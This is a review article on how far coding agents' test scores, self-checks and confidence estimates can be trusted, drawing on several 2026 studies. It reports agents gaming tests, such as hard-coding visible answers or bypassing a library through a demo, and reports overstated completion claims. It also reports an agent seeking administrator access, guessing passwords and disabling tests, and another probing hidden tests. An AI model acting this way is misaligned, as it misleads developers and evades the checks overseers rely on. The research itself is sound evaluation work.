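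The visible tests check one feature at a time, and the hidden tests combine features. For a database, one visible test might join two tables and another might group rows, while a hidden test does both in a single query. The specification already requires these combinations, and the reference solution passes both sets. Zhao and colleagues therefore use a simple subtraction to measure how far the visible tests flatter the work:

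gap = pass rate on visible tests − pass rate on hidden tests

Most agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but many failed far more of the hidden ones. Anthropic's agent Claude Code, running Opus 4.6, had average gaps of roughly 43 to 48 percentage points between its visible and hidden pass rates. Stronger models tended to have smaller gaps, but even the strongest had one.

The gap also grew with program size, by 28 points for every tenfold increase in code according to the abstract and about 27 according to the body of the paper. The body specifies that this is the trend in the 90th percentile, the level that only a tenth of runs exceed, so it describes the worst runs rather than typical ones. Size accounts for only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21). The worst gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000 lines, where a program passed every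 visible test and no hidden ones.

Zhao and colleagues call the gap reward hacking, which means scoring well on a measure without achieving the goal behind it. In one clear case, an agent asked to write a compiler instead stored the expected answers to the visible tests. Its program passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones.

Deliberate exploits like this were rare. More often, an agent built each feature separately and never made them work together. One database passed all its visible tests but only 35% of the hidden ones, because the code for grouping rows could not find columns from a joined table.

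Part of the gap may exist because combined features are harder to build. To test this, Zhao and colleagues added combined-feature tests to the visible set. On the database task, the gap fell from 35 points to 9, so the agent could do the work once visible tests covered it. On the compiler task the gap grew by 25 points, and on several others it barely changed. A large gap is good evidence that the visible score is misleading, but it doesn't show why.

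Giving agents more attempts did not reliably help either. In the compiler case, the agent had earlier written a genuine compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The program managing the attempts selected among them by visible score, so it kept the fake compiler. *AgentSWE* also found agents fitting their work to visible cases when asked to build other agents.

### A perfect score and a missing library

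A high score can also come from the wrong part of the delivered code. In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) gave agents a working data table written for React, a toolkit for building web pages. They asked the agents to rebuild it as a library (code that other programs can reuse) for another toolkit, Angular. The instructions asked for "standalone, reusable building blocks" and ruled out a single large demo.

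Ma and colleagues graded the agent's table library with 222 tests that operate the table in a web browser. A library displays nothing by itself, so the tests run on a demo page that is supposed to use it. The agent also writes the demo, so it can pass the tests by putting the behaviour there instead of in the library.

The study used GitHub Copilot's command-line agent with two models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. Each model made three attempts under each of three conditions, for a total of 18 runs. In the first condition, the agent had no access to the tests. In the second, it could run them and was told they were a development aid, not the goal. The third condition omitted that caution and some other guidance. Agents with access saw each test's name and whether it passed, but could not read its code.

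Ma and colleagues then examined four parts of each library: row selection, sorting, column resizing and keyboard navigation. They called a part dead if the library contained it but the demo used its own copy, and absent if only the demo had it.

| Access to the tests | Model | Scores out of 222 | Dead or absent parts, out of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Claude Opus 4.7 | 177, 165, 189 | 0 |
| None | GPT-5.5 | 148, 166, 173 | 0 |
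| Could run them, with the caution | Claude Opus 4.7 | 222, 222, 222 | 0 |
| Could run them, with the caution | GPT-5.5 | 221, 222, 161 | 6 |
| Could run them, without the caution | Claude Opus 4.7 | 222, 222, 222 | 4 |
| Could run them, without the caution | GPT-5.5 | 222, 221, 221 | 10 |

Eleven of the 12 runs with access scored 221 or 222, but in seven of those at least one part of the library was dead or absent. In the remaining run, which scored 161, the agent never ran the tests. It delivered a real but incomplete library, much like those from the agents without access.

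To confirm that part of a library was dead code, Ma and colleagues disabled it and reran the tests. In one GPT-5.5 run, all 29 resizing tests still passed. When they made the same change to a Claude library that the demo did use, 12 of the 29 failed. The test score is therefore not evidence of whether the dead code works.

The agents' reports gave little hint of this. One agent reported that it had reimplemented the table, with "222 passed", but it had delivered a single file of 1,758 lines and no library. Another listed services for selection, sorting and sizing among its work. A reviewer who looked for those services in the diff would have found them, but the demo never called them.

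Keeping the tests from the agents also left gaps in their work. Each of the six libraries built without access lacked between 33 and 74 of the tested behaviours. The agents had written their own tests, but these didn't run the table in a browser. One agent considered a browser test but decided that "the unit tests cover the logic".

Access seems to have narrowed the work even in runs that kept the library. All three Claude runs without access included the file needed to publish the library, along with 10 or 11 test files the agent had written. None of the six with access included that file or any tests written by the agent.

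The best results came from Claude with access and the caution, which passed every test and used all four parts in all three runs. But GPT-5.5 bypassed the library in two of its three runs despite the caution. With one task and three runs per cell, the experiment shows that this failure happens but not how common it is. Claude's better results also can't be attributed to the caution alone, because the instructions differed in other ways.

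### What training rewards

AI companies train coding models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a grader scores the model's attempts at many tasks and training makes the behaviour behind high scores more likely. For programming tasks, the grader is often a set of tests. If those tests cannot detect whether a demo uses its library, an attempt that ignores the library scores as high as one that builds it properly. Training then reinforces passing the tests, whether or not the attempt does the rest of what the developer asked.

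A model trained this way could learn to do what its developers intend, or to do whatever it expects the grader to reward. The two are hard to tell apart because they lead to the same behaviour whenever the grader rewards what the developers intend.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated them by changing what models believed about the grader. They trained two copies of a model on invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred one coding style and users preferred the alternative. In the other copy's documents, the preferences were the other way round. The styles, such as single or double quotation marks, have no right answer. For two styles A and B, the measure is:

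gap = (rate of A when the grader prefers A and users prefer B) − (rate of A when the grader prefers B and users prefer A)

A positive gap means the model follows the grader more than the users. Højmark and colleagues convert the rates to log-odds before subtracting, so that they can still detect a change in a style the model already uses almost always or almost never.

They applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a training run that was meant to improve capability and included no safety training. The models' tendency to side with the grader over users or OpenAI's leadership rose during the run, averaged over 14 coding evaluations. When the documents set two parties other than the grader against each other, the models' tendency to favor one over the other changed comparatively little.

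In a higher-stakes test, the model had promised something to a supervisor and could complete its coding task only by breaking the promise. A late version broke it 87% of the time when the documents said that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% when they said that it rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The effect of the model's belief about the grader grew from 16 percentage points to 78.

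Højmark and colleagues also studied gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download. The ordinary version shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 33 points, while a version trained to cheat on tests shifted by 86.

This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model more responsive to its grader, but it comes mainly from one training run, and the strength of the trend varied between evaluations. The o3 versions also lacked the safety training that a company would normally add before release.

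The study can't establish that this tendency caused the failures in SpecBench or *Building to the Test*. An agent may build database features in isolation because combining them is difficult, whatever it believes about grading. The Angular experiment is more suggestive. One GPT-5.5 agent said it would "implement only the behavior the harness can observe", and its library lacked selection, sorting and resizing.

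### What maintainers look for

Hiding the tests from an agent prevents it from fitting its work to them, but the work can still fall short if the tests leave something out. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) examined this by asking open-source maintainers to review agents' patches.

METR recruited four maintainers from three projects in SWE-bench Verified to review 296 patches for 95 tasks. The projects were the machine-learning library scikit-learn, the documentation tool Sphinx and the testing tool pytest. GPT-5 and four Claude models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote the patches. The published counts imply that 265 of the patches had passed the benchmark's tests and 31 had failed. METR included the failed patches to find out whether the tests were rejecting good work. Those patches covered 27 tasks, and METR found a wrongly rejected patch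 for only one of them.

Maintainers decided whether to accept each patch or request changes, as they would for an ordinary contribution, and gave a main reason for any rejection. METR didn't tell the maintainers whether a person or a model had written the patch. They could not run the project's tests or linters, so METR told them that the patches had passed an automated grader. It also asked them to overlook missing tests, which favoured the agents.

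The maintainers reviewed 47 human patches in the same way and accepted 68% of them, although the projects had accepted all 47 in the past. METR treated 68% as the highest rate anyone could expect and divided the agents' rates by it, so an agent with a 34% acceptance rate would receive an adjusted score of 50%.

After this adjustment, maintainers would still have rejected about half of the agents' test-passing patches. The models' average score was 24.2 percentage points lower under the maintainers' decisions than under the tests. Without the adjustment, it was 34.9 points lower.

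Maintainers rejected some patches because they did not fix the reported problem or had bugs of their own, and others because they broke code elsewhere in the project. Many rejected patches worked but had poor code quality, which includes wordy code and departures from the project's standards. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, the share of patches that the maintainers would accept barely rose, but many attempts went from failing the tests to having only quality problems. Sonnet 4.5 improved mostly in quality. GPT-5 did substantially worse on quality than the Claude models.

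A rejection for code quality matters more in a project that other people will maintain for years than in a script for one afternoon's work, where it may not matter at all. In the longer project, the developer also needs readable code, even if the bug report never mentions it, and a test that compares outputs does not check for that.

METR also expressed the difference as a time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, at which a model succeeds half the time. One model's estimated horizon was about 50 minutes when judged by the tests, but about 8 minutes when judged by the maintainers. This looks far worse than a halved pass rate because success usually declines gradually as tasks get longer, so a moderate drop in the success rate can mean a large drop in the time horizon.

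The maintainers' acceptance rate may also have been improving more slowly than the test scores, by 9.6 percentage points a year, but the evidence for this is weaker. The difference was not statistically significant at the 5% level, and it shrank to 4.1 points, with a very wide margin of error, when METR counted only models that were the best available on release. The leading models have changed several times since then, so the study is more useful for interpreting test scores than for judging how good today's agents are.

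### When most of the tests pass but the job is unfinished

SWE-bench tasks are small, and the human patches in METR's sample changed about 17 lines on average. Larger jobs have many requirements, and an agent can meet most of them without delivering anything complete.

*SWE-CoWork* (Xuan, 2026) describes a benchmark of 101 assignments, each in a different real software project. The agent works in a simulated company with 26 colleagues. It begins with a short briefing and has to find the remaining requirements by asking colleagues and searching workplace records, some of which conflict. Private tests then grade its code.

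According to Cornelißen's *Coding-Agenten scheitern an Rückfragen im Team* (2026), agents have eight hours, and the reference solutions add an average of nearly 3,000 lines across 60 files. An assignment counts as complete only if all its tests pass.

| Model | New tests passed | Assignments completed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 63.8% | 7 of 101 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.9% | 8 of 101 |
| Seed Evolving, the next best | 39.1% | 1 of 101 |

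Missing information explains part of the shortfall. When GPT-6 Astra had the full requirements from the start, it passed nearly 79% of the new tests, about 16 percentage points more than without them. It still completed only eight of the 101 assignments, failing at least one test in each of the others.

Claude Opus 5.5 usually asked the right colleague, but obtained only 64% of the requirements that colleagues held. It never followed up in 153 of the 450 cases where a colleague asked it to wait. Even so, of the failed tests that the researchers could link to a requirement, 56% failed although the agent knew what it had to do.

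In its handover notes, Opus 5.5 reported 826 requirements as done, but 255 of them (31%) failed their tests. Some of those failures could come from tests that enforce unstated details, a problem that audits of other benchmarks often found. A developer who relied on the notes would still have expected much more working code than the agent delivered.

The strict rule for completion makes the results look harsher than the average test scores do. The 8% figure is the relevant one if the code has to go live without further changes, but code with 63% of the required behaviour may still save a lot of work for a developer who will finish it by hand. The simulated colleagues were also a language model, GPT-5.6 Terra, so real colleagues might have been more or less helpful.

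*ORGWorld* (Wong, 2026) reports better results on another workplace benchmark, made up of 56 simulated working days in which agents handle company business instead of writing software. A day counts as solved only if the agent meets every responsibility and does nothing prohibited. Claude Fable 5.2 solved 69.6% of the days and Gemini 4 Carbon 55.4%, though 13 of the 18 models solved fewer than 20%. These results show that an all-or-nothing rule need not produce scores near zero. Because the two benchmarks set different work, they don't show that Fable would do as well on SWE-CoWork.

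### How far hidden tests and feedback would help

Hidden tests address the first cause fairly well. In SpecBench, models with almost identical visible scores had very different hidden scores, so the hidden tests distinguished models that the visible tests barely could. Hidden tests would also have exposed the fake compiler.

Hidden tests work as a check only while they stay hidden. If a developer repeatedly picks the attempt that scores best on them, the tests begin to influence the work just as visible tests do. Agents may also look for the hidden tests. Højmark and colleagues cite a separate METR evaluation in which GPT-5.6 Sol used its intermediate submissions to try to learn about a task's hidden tests.

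In the Angular experiment, a better remedy would be for evaluators to supply the demo that the tests run on in every run. An agent could not then pass by leaving the library out. Ma and colleagues did this for the runs without access, whose agents had built no demo. They wrote a small demo for each library and ran the 222 tests on that.

Hidden tests help much less with the second cause. The agents in METR's study had never seen the SWE-bench tests, yet the maintainers still rejected many of the patches that passed. More tests would catch some of the functional faults, but style and readability are hard to express as an expected output.

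The maintainers' judgement is also open to question, since they rejected 32% of human patches that their projects had already accepted. METR's adjustment allows for this, but it is based on only 47 patches. By a standard calculation, the true acceptance rate for such patches could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to 81%. If the maintainers accepted roughly 34% of the agents' test-passing patches, the adjusted rate would be between about 42% and 62%. There is a real shortfall across that whole range, but "half" is approximate.

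METR also tried a looser standard, counting a patch as successful if the maintainer thought it was more than 80% of the way to being acceptable. About 85% of the human patches met this standard. The agents' scores were still roughly half their test scores, so objections to small remaining details cannot explain most of the difference.

A stronger objection is that the agents had only one attempt. Human contributors normally revise their work after a maintainer comments on it, and the human patches in the study had already been through this review. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* similarly points out that in benchmarks built from open-source projects, the requirements often emerged from long exchanges between contributors and maintainers. An agent given only the original bug report doesn't see those exchanges.

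METR accepts this objection and does not claim that the agents could not produce acceptable patches. It expects that better instructions could fix many of the quality problems. Its result applies most directly to a developer who merges whatever passes the tests. One who reviews each patch and sends it back with comments might do considerably better, but METR did not measure how many rounds of review or how much of the maintainers' time that would take.

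## How reliable are the checks that agents run on their own work?

Coding agents usually check their work before they report it as finished. But the agent chooses what to check, and often decides what the right answer is, so passing its own checks is weaker evidence than passing a test somebody else wrote.

### When the code and the test share a mistake

Suppose the agent fixing the date parser misunderstands the request and writes the parser so that it still reads dates with hyphens as month first. It also adds a test that expects 05-12-2026 to mean 12 May. The test passes because it contains the same mistake as the parser.

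*Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) calls this a common-mode failure, in which two things made from the same interpretation go wrong on the same inputs. Having a second agent write the tests helps only if that agent doesn't pick up the misreading from the first agent's code or explanation. Two agents that run on the same model may also make the same mistake separately, because they share training data. An agent that understands the task perfectly may still test only the behaviour it had in mind, so a later change could break other working code without failing any test.

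Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, measured how much a model's own faulty code weakens the tests it writes. They had five models write short programs for tasks from three benchmarks, and kept one faulty program per task, choosing those that failed few of the benchmark's tests. Tests that the models wrote after the faulty code detected about 14% of the faults, while tests written without it detected 25%. Asking the models to reason step by step made no difference. Both figures are low because the study chose faults that were hard to detect, so the gap between them is more informative than either figure alone. Hiding the code removes only part of the problem, since the models still missed three quarters of the faults when they had not seen it.

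### How often agents catch their own errors

A final grade can't show whether an agent's check worked, because the agent may have changed its solution afterwards. Luo, Wei and colleagues solved this in *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* by grading the solution that the agent had at the moment it started checking. They ran ten models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and six Qwen models, three times each on the 89 command-line tasks of TerminalBench2.1. The harness, Terminus-2, does not tell agents to check their work. The analysis had four steps:

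1. Three language models read each log, found the tool call that produced the first complete solution, and recorded what the agent's next checks showed.
2. The researchers replayed the agent's commands up to that call in a fresh environment.
3. The benchmark's official grader judged the reconstructed solution.
4. The researchers compared this grade with the result of the agent's own check and with the grade of its final work.

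The replay produced a valid grade in 2,498 of 2,549 attempts.

| Measure | Average of ten models | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Agents that checked their first complete solution | 99.53% | 98% to 100% |
| Wrong solutions in which the check exposed an error | 61.43% | 49% to 72% |
| Error signals that were right | 92.65% | 85% to 99% |
| Correct solutions that passed the check | 90.25% | 87% to 93% |
| Solutions that passed the check and were correct | 51.52% | 30% to 67% |
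| Detected errors that the agent went on to repair | 49.36% | 24% to 76% |

Agents almost always checked their own work, but nearly four in ten wrong solutions passed these checks, and about half of the solutions that passed were wrong. The checks were still worth running, as 31.9% of first solutions were correct on average, compared with 57.3% of final ones.

In one successful case, an agent had to complete a proof that addition gives the same result in either order. It wrote the proof and ran the proof checker Coq, which rejected one line. The agent corrected the line, and Coq accepted the proof. The agent chose to run this check, but Coq checked the proof by rules that the agent's misunderstanding could not affect, whereas an agent that writes its own expected answers can carry a misunderstanding into them.

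The language models labelled the logs leniently. They counted a narrow check as a pass, even if it only confirmed that a file existed, and they counted an error as detected if the output showed it, whether or not the agent noticed. Agents may therefore have overlooked some of the errors they failed to repair. On 20 logs that people had also labelled, the three models' accuracy ranged from 77% to 87%. Official graders also make mistakes, as the benchmark audits described earlier showed.

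Stronger models did not catch a larger share of their errors. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash detected just under half, while Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which solved far fewer tasks, detected 72%. A plausible reason is that stronger models make fewer obvious mistakes, so more of their errors are subtle. Stronger models were much better at fixing the errors their checks exposed. GPT-5.5 fixed 75% of them, compared with 25% for the Qwen model.

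Training can improve checking and repair. Luo and colleagues had three smaller models each work until they reached a first complete solution, then had a stronger model take over to check and repair it. They trained the smaller models on these checks and repairs. The smaller models' success rates rose by 10 to 17 percentage points, and a little over half of the average gain came from what they did after their first solution.

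An error that an agent misses at first can stay in its code for a long time. *FeatureArc* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) had ten agents build software features in 2 to 10 stages. Each stage extended the agent's own earlier code, and nobody told the agent whether that code had passed the hidden tests. In 94.9% of the stages that followed a failed one, the agent never noticed the earlier error. Agents passed the tests of new behaviour in 22.6% of stages after a failure and 70.2% after a success, although harder features could explain part of the difference.

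### What a passed self-check is worth

How far a pass should raise a developer's trust depends on how likely the work was to be correct beforehand. Bayes' theorem gives the relation most simply in odds, meaning the chance that the work is correct divided by the chance that it is wrong:

odds after a pass = odds before × (share of correct work that passes ÷ share of wrong work that passes)

In the study by Luo and colleagues, about 90% of correct solutions passed the agents' own checks. The agents detected 61% of wrong solutions, so about 39% of them passed. A pass therefore multiplies the odds that a solution is correct by 90 ÷ 39, or about 2.3. The table applies these rates to 100 solutions.

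| Chance of being correct before the check | Correct solutions that pass | Wrong solutions that pass | Chance of being correct after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 27 | 27 | about 50% |
| 80% | 72 | 8 | about 90% |

After the same passing check, the agent's work has an even chance of being correct on a hard task and a fairly good chance on an easy one. The estimate of that chance before the check has to come from elsewhere, such as the agent's record on similar tasks. The next section considers whether an agent's own stated probability could be used as that estimate.

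An error signal is stronger evidence than a pass, because about 61% of wrong solutions produce one and at most 10% of correct ones do. But the 92.65% accuracy of error signals also depends on how many first solutions in the study were wrong. If 80% of an agent's solutions were correct, then at the same rates only about 60% of its error signals would be right. An agent that trusted every failed check could spend much of its effort changing code that was already correct.

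These results are approximate because they use averages across models. The multiplier for individual models ranges from about 1.8 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GPT-5.5 to 3.1 for two of the Qwen models. Across that range, a pass would raise a 30% chance to between 43% and 57%, and an 80% chance to between 88% and 92%. The calculation also assumes that agents catch the same share of errors on easy tasks as on hard ones, which may not be true.

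A developer also can't multiply by 2.3 again each time the agent repeats a check. A second pass adds that much only if the second check would go wrong for different reasons from the first, so rerunning the same mistaken test adds nothing.

### What agents' tests check

Many agents write new tests as they work, but this seems to have little effect on whether they solve the task. In *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) ran six models on SWE-bench Verified with a harness that leaves testing optional. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 74.4% of tasks and wrote at least one new test file in 83% of tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 71.8% but wrote a new test file in only 0.6%.

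Those two models differ in many other ways, so Chen and colleagues changed the instructions and ran the same models again. When they told GPT-5.2 to write tests, it did so in 322 tasks where it had written none before. It still solved 359 of the 500 tasks, with 27 new successes offset by 27 new failures, and it produced 20% more text. When they told Kimi K2 Thinking not to write tests, its total fell from 317 to 304, a drop small enough to be due to chance, and the model read about half as much text.

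The experiment suggests that the number of test files an agent writes is a poor guide to the quality of its work. It doesn't show that checking is useless, because the researchers counted only new files with names that marked them as tests. An agent that wrote no such files may still have run the project's existing tests or tried out its code with a quick command.

Part of the reason may be that these files often test very little. In the tasks that Claude solved, its test files contained an average of 25 print statements and only about five assertions. An assertion fails if a stated condition is false, but a print statement only shows a value and leaves the agent to judge it, so a test that just prints a parsed date finishes without an error even if the date is wrong. Depending on the model, 15% to 20% of the assertions checked only that something existed or had the right type, while 35%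 to 43% compared a result with an exact expected value.

The tests that agents submit in pull requests are often weak too. In *All Smoke, No Alarm* (2026), Banik, Chowdhury and Shamim searched for assertions in 86,156 changes to test files from 33,596 pull requests by five agents. Of those changes, 80.2% added no explicit check or only a weak one, such as confirming that a result was not empty.

That figure overstates the problem, because a change to an existing file may leave good assertions in place without adding any. Among new files, which allow a fairer comparison, the share with a strong check, such as one against an expected value, ranged from 18% for OpenAI Codex to 67% for Claude Code. The pull requests date from December 2024 to July 2025, so current agents may do better. The search identified assertions only by their form, so it could count a wrong check as strong, as it would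 the mistaken test for hyphenated dates.

### When every requirement is "verified"

Agents can also report far more verification than their checks support. In *Finding the Right Fit*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) read the logs of all 45 tasks that the model Kimi K3, running in the openJiuwen harness, failed on a 63-task subset of Terminal-Bench 4. In 35 of the 45, the agent finished with a final report, and in all 35 reports it claimed to have verified every specified requirement.

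The other 18 tasks succeeded. Even if all 18 ended with the same assurance, only 18 of 53 such assurances, or 34%, would have been true. By the same calculation as before, the assurance would multiply the odds of success by at most 1.3. These figures come from one pairing of model and harness. openJiuwen also asks the agent to re-check every stated requirement before it finishes, which may have encouraged the wording.

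In one task, the agent had to design a simple game console chip whose video output matched a reference image pixel by pixel. The agent could not see the reference, so it built its own model of the console and compared the chip's output with that. After the agent fixed some real defects, a few pixels still differed. It then compared frame 40 from the chip with frame 60 from its model, found no differences and reported a perfect match. When the harness prompted it to check again, it used the same comparison for seven more turns. The grader found 123 of 61,440 pixels wrong. With another harness, DeepSeek Harness, the same language model removed the remaining defect and passed every test.

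In three of the 35 cases, the agent had seen a sign of the real fault and explained it away, for instance by blaming its own test program. The grader failed the work on those same points. Li and colleagues argue that more checking cannot replace a clear criterion to check against, and the console case supports this.

### Evidence that does not change what the agent does

A check can also give the right answer and still have no effect on the agent's work. Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues tested this in *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (2026) with FixedBench, 200 tasks from SWE-bench Verified in which the bug has already been fixed. The right response is to leave the program unchanged, though the agent may add tests or comments. Five models made unnecessary changes to the code in 35% to 65% of cases, even though the latest entry in the project's history showed the fix.

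The logs of Claude Sonnet 4.6 suggest that failing to notice the fix was only part of the problem.

| Instructions to Sonnet 4.6 | Acknowledged that the bug was fixed | Left the code alone |
|---|---|---|
| The bug report only | 68.0% | 65.0% |
| Reproduce the bug, then fix it | 79.5% | 65.5% |
| Reproduce the bug, then fix it or report that it is gone | 81.0% | 80.5% |

Telling the agent to reproduce the bug made it more likely to recognise that the bug was already fixed, but no more likely to leave the code alone. It left the code alone more often only when the instructions made "no change needed" an acceptable result. A language model judged whether the agent had recognised the fix, with about 80% precision against human labels, so small differences in recognition rates mean little.

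Agents told that they may leave code unchanged are more likely to do so even when it still needs fixing. Gloaguen and colleagues gave the agents 150 tasks in which a weaker model's patch had failed to fix the bug properly. Sonnet wrongly left the code alone in 70.7% of cases when given only the bug report, and in 81.3% with the permissive instructions. For GPT-5.4 mini, the figure rose from 77.3% to 93.6%. The agents often could not tell a faulty repair from a finished one, and no wording of the instructions solved this problem.

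Agents also persist when they have good evidence that they cannot finish. In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) took 102 solvable repair tasks and introduced faults into the environment, such as making the source files read-only. They wrote rules for when the log contained enough evidence to identify each fault, then ran eight models with a limit of 80 steps. The agents could stop at any time and mark their work as unverified. For six kinds of fault that only outside help could remove, the log contained enough evidence in 98.6% of runs, after an average of about 7.5 steps, but a third of the runs continued to the limit.

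In one run, Gemini 3.5 Flash had evidence by its fifth step that the files belonged to the system's administrator and that it could not change their permissions. It kept trying to write to them, tried to gain administrator access, disabled the failing test and ran out of steps. Requests for actions like these, including guessing passwords and weakening tests, appeared in 3.8% of runs with such faults. They always came after the log contained sufficient evidence of the fault, though this doesn't establish that the model had recognized it.

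Giving the agent a tool to ask a person for help, with instructions on when to use it, cut the share of runs that reached the limit from 33.5% to 6.6%. Unsafe requests fell to under 1%. In ten runs, however, the agent asked for help unnecessarily, giving up on a temporary fault that would have cleared after two failed calls.

The tool made almost no difference when the reported bug was already absent. Agents responded correctly in 10.7% of those runs without the tool and 11.5% with it. Both rates are far below those on FixedBench, partly because Chen and colleagues also required the agent to report that the bug was absent.

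An agent that stops in time can still give an incomplete account of its work. A language model rated 3,149 of the requests for help. By its ratings, nearly all named the obstacle and the help needed, but 35.7% described the agent's progress incompletely, often omitting what it had already fixed or verified.

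## Do agents' confidence estimates match their test results?

A developer could ask an agent how likely its work is to be correct, use the answer as a starting probability, and then adjust it if the work passes the agent's self-check. Judging whether "70% likely to succeed" is a good estimate requires test results from many tasks, because the work on any one task either passes or fails.

### Turning stated confidence into a score

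Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, define the quantity that the agent has to estimate, which they call P(IS), for "probability that I succeed":

P(IS) = P(the agent succeeds at the task | the information available so far)

An agent may estimate its chance of success from the task description alone, or it may also have the repository, part of the action log or a finished patch. The right estimate can therefore change during the work. An agent with a 30% chance of success at the start may have a 90% chance once it has found the faulty line.

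Four measures compare such estimates with test results. Let p be the stated probability for a task, and let y be 1 if the work passes and 0 if it fails.

- Overconfidence is the average of p minus the share of tasks that pass.
- The Brier score is the average of (p − y)². Lower is better, and an agent that always answers 50% scores 0.25.
- Expected calibration error (ECE) groups tasks with similar estimates into bins. It takes the gap between the average estimate and the success rate in each bin, ignores the sign, and averages the gaps in proportion to the number of tasks in each bin.
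- AUROC, used earlier to score judges, is the probability that a randomly chosen success has a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure. Ties count as half.

Suppose agent A attempts ten tasks. It reports 90% confidence on five, of which four pass, and 70% on the other five, of which one passes.

The agent's estimates averaged 80% but its pass rate was 50%, so it was overconfident by 30 percentage points. For the Brier score, each pass at 90% adds 0.01 and each fail adds 0.81, while each pass at 70% adds 0.09 and each fail adds 0.49. The total is 2.90, which divided by the ten estimates gives 0.29. For expected calibration error (ECE), the gap between estimate and pass rate is 10 points in one bin (90% against 80%) and 50 points in the other (70% against 20%). The average gap is 30 points, so the ECE is 0.30.

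Pairing each success with each failure gives 25 pairs. Agent A gave the success a higher estimate in 16 pairs, the same estimate in eight and a lower estimate in one. Counting each tie as half, its AUROC is (16 + 4) ÷ 25, or 0.80.

Agent B has the same test results as agent A but estimates 50% every time. The last row of the table shows agent A's estimates adjusted to match the success rate in each of the two groups, with 80% in place of 90% and 20% in place of 70%.

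| Estimates | Overconfidence | Brier score | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A: 90% or 70% | 30 points | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| Agent B: always 50% | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Agent A, recalibrated: 80% or 20% | 0 | 0.16 | 0 | 0.80 |

Agent A's confidence estimates rank its tasks well but are badly calibrated, while agent B's are perfectly calibrated but don't distinguish likely successes from likely failures. Only A's estimates would help a developer decide which patches to review first, but a developer who accepted every patch rated 70% or higher would accept all five of A's failures. The Brier score reflects both calibration and the ability to distinguish successes from failures, and A's poor calibration gives it a worse score than B until someone corrects its estimates.

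ECE can also miss errors that cancel within a bin. If five tasks rated 59% all fail and five rated 41% all pass, the average estimate and the success rate in a bin from 40% to 60% are both 50%, so the bin's error is zero. *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (2019) gives an example of extreme miscalibration with an ECE of 0.003.

A single probability also doesn't show why an agent is unsure. An agent unsure whether 05/12/2026 means May 12 or December 5 should ask the developer, whereas one facing a difficult repair may only need to work carefully. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, Matsnev (2026) had agents report their confidence in the next action separately from their doubt about what the user wanted. The agents were tested on simulated household tasks, half of them deliberately underspecified. Averaged over five models, the F1 score for asking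 when needed was 73% higher with separate reports than with a single confidence figure.

### Estimates before, during and after the work

Kaddour and colleagues had GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 attempt 100 randomly chosen SWE-bench Pro tasks. A second agent running the same model then estimated the chance that each attempt had succeeded. This agent could read files and search the code but not run or change anything. It worked in a separate session, so its estimates measure a model's confidence in another copy's work, which may differ from the original agent's confidence.

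The second agent saw the task and the repository before the work, and also saw the patch afterwards. In one version of the later review, Kaddour and colleagues told it to look for bugs before giving its estimate. The table gives the average estimates, with AUROC in brackets.

| Model | Tasks passed | Estimate before | Estimate after | After, looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% (0.62) | 73% (0.58) | 61% (0.55) |
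| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% (0.53) | 77% (0.51) | 62% (0.57) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% (0.64) | 61% (0.55) | 47% (0.64) |

Every average estimate was well above the success rate. Every set of estimates also had a worse Brier score than the 0.25 an agent would get by always answering 50%. Claude came closest, with 0.26 when it looked for bugs, while Gemini's scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.77. Across models and methods, 62% of estimates for failed patches were 70% or higher, but only 11% of estimates for successful patches were below 30%.

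The rankings were weak too, but each model had only 22 to 35 successes, too few to measure precisely how weak. GPT's AUROC after the work was 0.58, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.46 to 0.70, which includes both guessing (0.5) and a moderately useful ranking. All three models ranked tasks slightly better before they saw a patch than in an ordinary review afterwards, but none of the differences was statistically significant.

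Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch distracts the reviewer from how hard the task is. In one task, an agent had to add a dark-mode setting to the web browser qutebrowser. Before the work began, it estimated a 45% chance of success because it was unsure of the exact name that the underlying browser engine used. After seeing a patch whose "logic seems sound", it estimated 82%, but the patch failed.

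The models also estimated the chance of success partway through a run, based on the log so far. Claude's average estimate fell from 58% at the one-quarter point to 17% at the three-quarter point, and GPT's fell from 67% to 47%. The drop was little help in predicting the outcome, because confidence fell by similar amounts in runs that succeeded and runs that failed. Claude's even fell slightly more in the successful runs.

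GPT's ECE was 0.19 three quarters of the way through the work and 0.42 afterwards, but its AUROC at the three-quarter point was only 0.53. Like agent B's, its average confidence was closer to the actual pass rate, though its estimates did little to separate the tasks that would pass from those that would fail.

Asking several models did not help much either. Before work on a task began, all three models agreed on whether it was more likely to pass or fail in 87% of cases, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right.

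### Why asking for bugs helped some models more than others

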